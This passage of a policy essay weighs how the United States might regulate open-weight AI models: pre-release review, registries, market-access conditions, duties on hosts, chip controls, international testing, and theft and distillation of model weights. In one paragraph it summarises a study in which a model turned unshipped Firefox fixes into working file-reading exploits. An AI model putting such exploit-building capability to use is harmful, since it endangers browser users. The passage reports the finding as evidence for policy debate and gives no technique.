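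However, finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until the fix reaches users. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested GLM-5.3 on security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped. With about $1,000 of computing power, the model worked out what each fix was for and built an attack that could read files on the computer of anyone who visited a web page. The attack compromised six recent versions of Firefox. If companies are slow to ship their fixes, a rush of fixes during the delay can therefore give attackers a list of targets.

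Others doubt that the delay mattered much. In early autumn the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that if Mythos had leaked in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", with more attacks but no sudden change in the kind of risk. Lambert's evidence was that little had happened in the month after GLM-5.3's weights came out. After a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in October, Lambert largely stood by the argument in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) but was nervous about it. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because defenders had already spent months fixing things when GLM-5.3 arrived, and it can't show what would have happened without those months. Anthropic can't show that those months prevented a disaster, either.

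Six months is too short to develop and distribute most defenses against biological weapons. The delay would still shorten by six months the time in which someone could start an epidemic with the model's help. That is useful if the danger is high, but a reviewer couldn't expect the world to be much safer when the outsider's model was released.

When a model is harmless, or an equivalent one is already available, blocking its release only moves users to models from developers outside the rules. A hospital that wanted to run an American model on its own machines would download a Chinese one instead.

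Foreign developers undermine penalties at least as much as they undermine review, since an American authority would struggle to collect a fine from a Chinese company such as Moonshot. Their releases are a reason to doubt any restriction on the developers the rules do cover, without favoring penalties over review.

### Controls after a foreign release

The government can still regulate companies that use or distribute a foreign model in the United States. Thomas proposes that the supervising agency keep a registry of open-weight models that it had tested at public expense. American companies could deploy only models on the registry. If a model failed, someone could add safeguards and pay for another test. Each company would also have to declare, under penalty, that it hadn't retrained the model in a way that weakened its safeguards or made it more dangerous.

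Thomas thinks foreign developers of open weights have no incentive to comply, so the registry would put the burden of compliance on companies that American courts can reach. It would work well for a bank that wants a customer-service chatbot. A careful company would have to test its own version before making the declaration, because ordinary retraining can weaken safeguards by accident. Thomas accepts that no scheme will stop a determined user from getting a foreign model, but argues that businesses account for most use and much of the risk. Businesses probably do account for most accidents and everyday misuse, but they account for very little of the risk that someone will deliberately start an epidemic.

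MacCarthy would ban any model from being sold or offered in the United States unless it complied with American safety rules. The ban would apply to sites such as Hugging Face and to cloud computing companies. Some people object that only outlaws would then have the weights. MacCarthy replies that governments ban guns, pirated films and images of child abuse even though some people still get them, and that a ban would keep ordinary companies and casual users away from a dangerous model.

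That is a fair reply if the aim is to reduce how often people misuse a model, just as a ban on pirated films succeeds if it stops most copying. But a ban on a model that can help make a pathogen could stop 99% of users and still fail, because one remaining user might be enough to cause the harm it was meant to prevent.

Market access gives the U.S. government some influence even over a company that releases its weights for free. Moonshot sells access to its models, and the license for Kimi K3 requires some companies that host it for others to sign a separate agreement, TechInformed reports. If the United States banned hosting the model, Moonshot could lose American customers and any payments from American hosts, so it might submit to testing to keep them. A developer that wanted only prestige, or had Chinese state support, would have less reason to submit.

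Duties on hosts, the companies that run models for other people, would probably do the most against ordinary criminals. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, about seven times as many as Llama 3.1 405B, so few people can run it on their own machines and most will use a host. Some hosts are very large. Fireworks handles over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume that OpenAI's service for software developers handled at the end of March, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026). A host sees every request, so it can filter answers and block users just as the developer of a closed model can. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Truth on the Market, 2026), which opposes export controls, also says that the companies that provide access are often best placed to act.

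A company that rents out bare machines knows who is paying and how much computing power they use, but it usually can't tell which model they are running without inspecting their data. It could check customers' identities, which would deter some of them, but a careful attacker would rent machines in another country or use stolen ones.

Export controls could apply to published weights, to access to a hosted model, or to the chips that developers need. Controls on published weights are the weakest of the three. Just Security points out that they would require developers to check the identity of everyone who downloaded a model, which would end open access, and that they would do little about misuse inside the United States. These controls also can't stop a Chinese company from publishing weights it made in China. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open weights, but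 only if they target the right chokepoints.

Chips are the most promising of these chokepoints. Anthropic wants a ban on selling powerful chips to China, prosecution of smugglers, and measures to prevent Chinese companies from distilling American models on a large scale. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) agrees that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power, but notes that DeepSeek still released highly competitive open-weight models, partly because developers keep finding ways to do more with fewer chips. Chip controls might therefore delay a release, but they can't be relied on to prevent one. A longer delay would make a review of American models more useful.

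| Measure | Whom it reaches | Whom it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Registry of cleared models | American companies that deploy open weights | Individuals with private copies, and users abroad |
| Market-access condition | Foreign developers that want American customers | Developers that don't need the American market |
| Duties on hosts | People who use a model through an American service | Anyone who runs it privately or through a foreign host |
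| Chip controls | Foreign developers that need American chips | Developers with enough chips already, or smuggled ones |

A determined attacker can avoid all of these measures because none of them affects private copies. The attacker needs to find the weights on one foreign site and rent or buy enough hardware, and won't register the model or sign a declaration. Anthropic observed, when it opposed a ban on American companies' use of Chinese models, that the people it worries about are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

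The Trump administration considered acting against open models in July, after Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at a much lower price. The options included sanctions on Chinese companies accused of distillation, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Mozilla reports that by September, Washington had debated a ban and decided against it.

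### Testing that includes China

Anthropic thinks mandatory testing has to be global to work, and that China might agree to a limited version because an epidemic would threaten China too. MacCarthy expects cooperation to be easiest where the common interest is narrow and technical, and cites joint police work against online scams and child abuse. Thomas favors Google's plan for each country to test its own companies' models and recognize other countries' approvals.

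Reciprocal recognition of approvals works better for closed models than for open ones. The United States could keep a closed model off the American market if it distrusted China's approval, but once China approved an open model, anyone in the world could download it. The most lenient country would in effect set the standard for everyone. An agreement on open weights would therefore need stronger terms, such as a promise to consult the other side before approving a model that reached a new level of danger, and a right for either side to ask for more tests.

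Neither government would find this easy. Reviewers need to know which cyber abilities count as dangerous before they can test a model for them, and the American threshold is classified. Each side might also suspect the other of using safety as a pretext to slow a competitor. Hedlin thinks the United States would be more likely to reach an agreement if it published strong open models of its own, because both countries would then give up something comparable. Without such models, an American proposal could look like an attempt to cripple China's AI industry.

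### Whether strict review would cede open models to China

Hedlin argues more broadly that if the United States abandoned open weights, the world would use Chinese models, which may have weaker safeguards. Closed American models couldn't fully replace open ones, because many users need cheap models they can modify and run privately. Just Security similarly warns that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China and would spread Chinese models further. Governments, universities and small companies that build on those models might then find it costly to switch.

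This is a strong argument against a ban but a weaker one against a short review. Amazon's Ergo already trails Kimi K3.1 Pro by about three months on Raschka's measure, even though no American rule required Amazon to get approval. A 30-day review would lengthen the gap to about four months if Amazon submitted the finished model and waited. If reviewers quickly cleared models no more dangerous than those already available, most American open-weight developers would wait much less, because their models are behind the leading Chinese ones.

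For some developers of open models, money may be a bigger obstacle than regulation. Hedlin notes that they struggle to raise it because investors see less profit in weights that anyone can have free. Hedlin proposes that the government promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet set standards of performance and safety. This would give developers a reason to pass safety tests even if the law didn't require them. An essay in Lawfare rejects the assumption that the United States shouldn't regulate AI because China won't.

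The disadvantage of review would be greatest if an American developer caught up with its Chinese rivals and was ready to publish the strongest open weights in the world, since a month's delay could send users to one of those rivals. Review could also prevent the most harm in that case, because no developer outside the rules would have published an equal model yet.

### Theft, leaks and copied abilities

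A model still exists after a reviewer blocks its release, and someone may steal it. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them for anyone to download. No filing rule would have prevented that, because the person who posted them would not have filed, and a penalty would not have deterred someone who expected to stay anonymous.

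Spies would probably keep stolen weights secret, so far fewer people could misuse them than after a public release. But a government has more skill and computing power than most criminals. Anthropic thinks the most dangerous model may be one that an authoritarian state trains in secret and gives only to its military and security services. Reviewing public releases would not affect such a model.

Developers can also copy some of a closed model's abilities without its weights through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. The Decoder suggests this may explain why Kimi K3 was so far behind on cyberattacks. A closed model's safeguards block many requests for help with hacking, so a model trained on its answers would learn less about hacking than about ordinary programming. If so, safeguards on closed models also make distilled open models less dangerous, and a reviewer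 has a reason to test those safeguards even when the developer doesn't plan to publish the weights.

Security standards can reduce theft and leaks, and either approach could include them. A reviewer could refuse to let a developer train or deploy a very capable model until outside experts had tried to steal it. A regulator that relied on penalties could fine a developer for poor security after a theft. The regulator would know which company had lost the weights, even if it could not identify the thief.
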